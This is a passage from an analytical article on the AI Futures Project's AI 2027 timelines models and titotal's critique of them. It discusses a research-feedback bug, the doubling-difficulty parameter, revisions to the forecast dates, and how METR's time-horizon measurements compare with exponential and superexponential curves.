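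Lifland and his colleagues argued in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Extending the 10% rule backwards gives an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon a doubling time of about 16 years. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the starting doubling time, which was uncertain.

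### Running the model backwards

A model of steady trends should roughly reproduce the past when run backwards, but titotal found that this one did not. Its superexponential version fitted METR's older results poorly. The model also implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years.

The cause was largely a bug in the research feedback. Lifland had meant the speed-up from AI to rise gradually from 1.1 times in early 2025 to 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. He wanted to interpolate only the part above 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been

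1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code instead gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The same mistake pushed the speed-up below 1 for past dates. After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted the older horizons much better, and the exponential one fitted the earliest results worse because its 4.5-month doubling time was shorter than that of the long-run trend. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the improved fit to luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. A good fit to a few old results is weak support for a curve, as titotal's two rival curves show.

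Lifland's median in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller fixes. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

By the group's own accounting, the original date was too early mainly because the model overestimated research feedback. Most of the change had little to do with whether longer tasks get easier. Fixing the bug added nine months, and accounting better for diminishing returns to research added 13. Lifland also made superexponential growth more likely as horizons grew, instead of having it start immediately or never, which added five months. Treating the 10% figure as uncertain added one month.

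### The doubling-difficulty parameter

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original models in December 2025. It measures progress in effective compute, the training compute that developers would need to match a model's performance using the training methods of a fixed reference year. Effective compute rises when developers use more chips for training or find better algorithms.

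If the first doubling of the horizon takes a tenfold increase in effective compute τ times over, the next takes d × τ such increases, then d² × τ, and so on. The total for n doublings is

τ × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

The model accounts for research feedback separately, through faster growth in effective compute. This distinguishes the two claims that a chart of horizon against date combines.

The table shows how much progress each value of d requires, starting from a 15-minute horizon. The unit is the progress needed for the first doubling.

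| d | One work-year | 100 work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 19.6 | never |
| 0.92 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Kokotajlo is unsure whether automating coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Going from one work-year to 100 takes 6.6 units of progress if d is 1, but only 1.8 if d is 0.92. A lower d therefore makes the forecast date earlier and less sensitive to the unknown requirement.

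The new model's main milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. One reader who set d to 1 in the online version, which makes growth exponential, got a forecast of 2042 for this milestone. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own settings for the other parameters. Exponential growth delayed his forecast by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the forecast with exponential growth was 2030. An early date therefore doesn't require superexponential growth if the recent pace continues.

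### Why the forecasters chose 0.92

After the critique, Lifland and his colleagues decided they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, even though their forecast dates had moved later. They relied mainly on Kokotajlo's argument from unlimited human horizons and on the idea that longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes.

Lifland chose a value for d by using his own coding experience to compare the difficulty of different steps, without first working out which values those comparisons implied.

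- Comparing the step from one hour to four with the step from one week to four gave a d of about 0.93. At that value, the longer step takes about 68% as much progress as the shorter one.
- Comparing the step from one week to four with the step from one year to four gave a d of about 0.7, so the longer step takes only about 13% as much progress.

A single d can't match both answers. Lifland's intuition was that doublings become much easier at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, but the model makes each doubling easier than the last by the same percentage from the start. He tried other curves but found none that was as simple and fitted his intuitions better. The group settled on a median of 0.92 because 0.7 fitted past horizons poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

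This makes 0.92 a compromise between the intuitions of one forecaster, Lifland, and a few years of data. If Lifland's intuitions are right, doubling times in the model start shrinking too early and then shrink too slowly. Steady exponential growth in measured horizons below a week would not contradict those intuitions.

The forecast also moved by far more than this parameter can explain. With median settings, the original model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. The new superexponential model predicts one in December 2031, about five years later than the original superexponential version. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to weaker research feedback, about one to slower expected growth in compute and staff, and about one to counting compute for experiments as an input to research.

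The remaining year came from changes to other parameters. About 0.6 years of it was due to 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old settings predicted. Both versions assume shrinking doubling times, so a forecast that misses by years doesn't necessarily show that this assumption is wrong.

In early 2026 the forecast dates reversed direction and moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was that they switched to METR's expanded task set, which had made past growth look faster. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

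### The scenario's grades

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. If progress continued at that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, which moves it from March 2027 to around March 2028.

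The 65% averages very different predictions, so it doesn't directly test the horizon curve. One low score was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research. The forecasters had assumed too much uplift at the start because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. According to AI Futures Project comments on the grading, the forecasters' uplift estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. A comment on Second Thoughts likewise attributes the low score mostly to a revised view of the level of uplift, not its growth. It adds that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than the scenario predicted.

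### Horizons since April 2025

Early comparisons between the scenario and new METR results used a curve that the AI Futures Project had drawn separately for the scenario's website, without using its model. Each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, but a bug gave the curve a different shape. When OpenAI's next models landed near this curve, Kokotajlo said the result seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction, though it was far too early to tell. The group now considers the match minor evidence, mostly about how fast horizons were doubling and not about whether the doubling time was shrinking.

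GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025 was a better test of the model. The group calculated that this implied a doubling time of about seven months since the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about four since the forecast's publication. (The four-month figure counts 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August. The actual interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months.)

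In a later exchange, titotal argued that METR's exponential trend had held up and that the superexponential prediction had not. The next table compares METR's measurements with three simple curves that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons in February 2025. None of the curves includes research feedback.

| | 80% horizon, GPT-5 (August 2025) | 80% horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
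|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, starting at 4.5 months | 35 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes | 6.8 hours |
| Constant 4.5 months | 34 minutes | 1 hour 26 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| METR's original constant 7 months | 26 minutes | 46 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Measured | 26 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

GPT-5's 80% horizon fell almost exactly on METR's line. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that line but below both faster curves. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Starting in April instead of February, as Lifland and Jurkovic's simulations did, lowers the two faster predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1 hour 21 minutes and 1 hour 12 minutes. The measured value then nearly matches the constant 4.5-month curve.

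For the 50% horizon, however, METR's seven-month line falls below the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6, while both faster curves fall inside it. titotal's judgement therefore fits the 80% horizon for GPT-5 but not the later 50% result. Neither result is conclusive, because METR changed its tasks between the measurements and the 80% horizon is sensitive to how METR fits its curves.

The table provides fairly good evidence that a seven-month doubling time was too slow for this period, but almost none about whether doubling times are shrinking. After nearly a year, the superexponential curve was only 18% above the constant 4.5-month curve, far less than the uncertainty in a single horizon estimate. For November 2026, the superexponential curve predicts a 50% horizon of about 63 hours, and the constant curve predicts about 25. A gap that large should be detectable, but when METR measured these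 models, it considered its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours.
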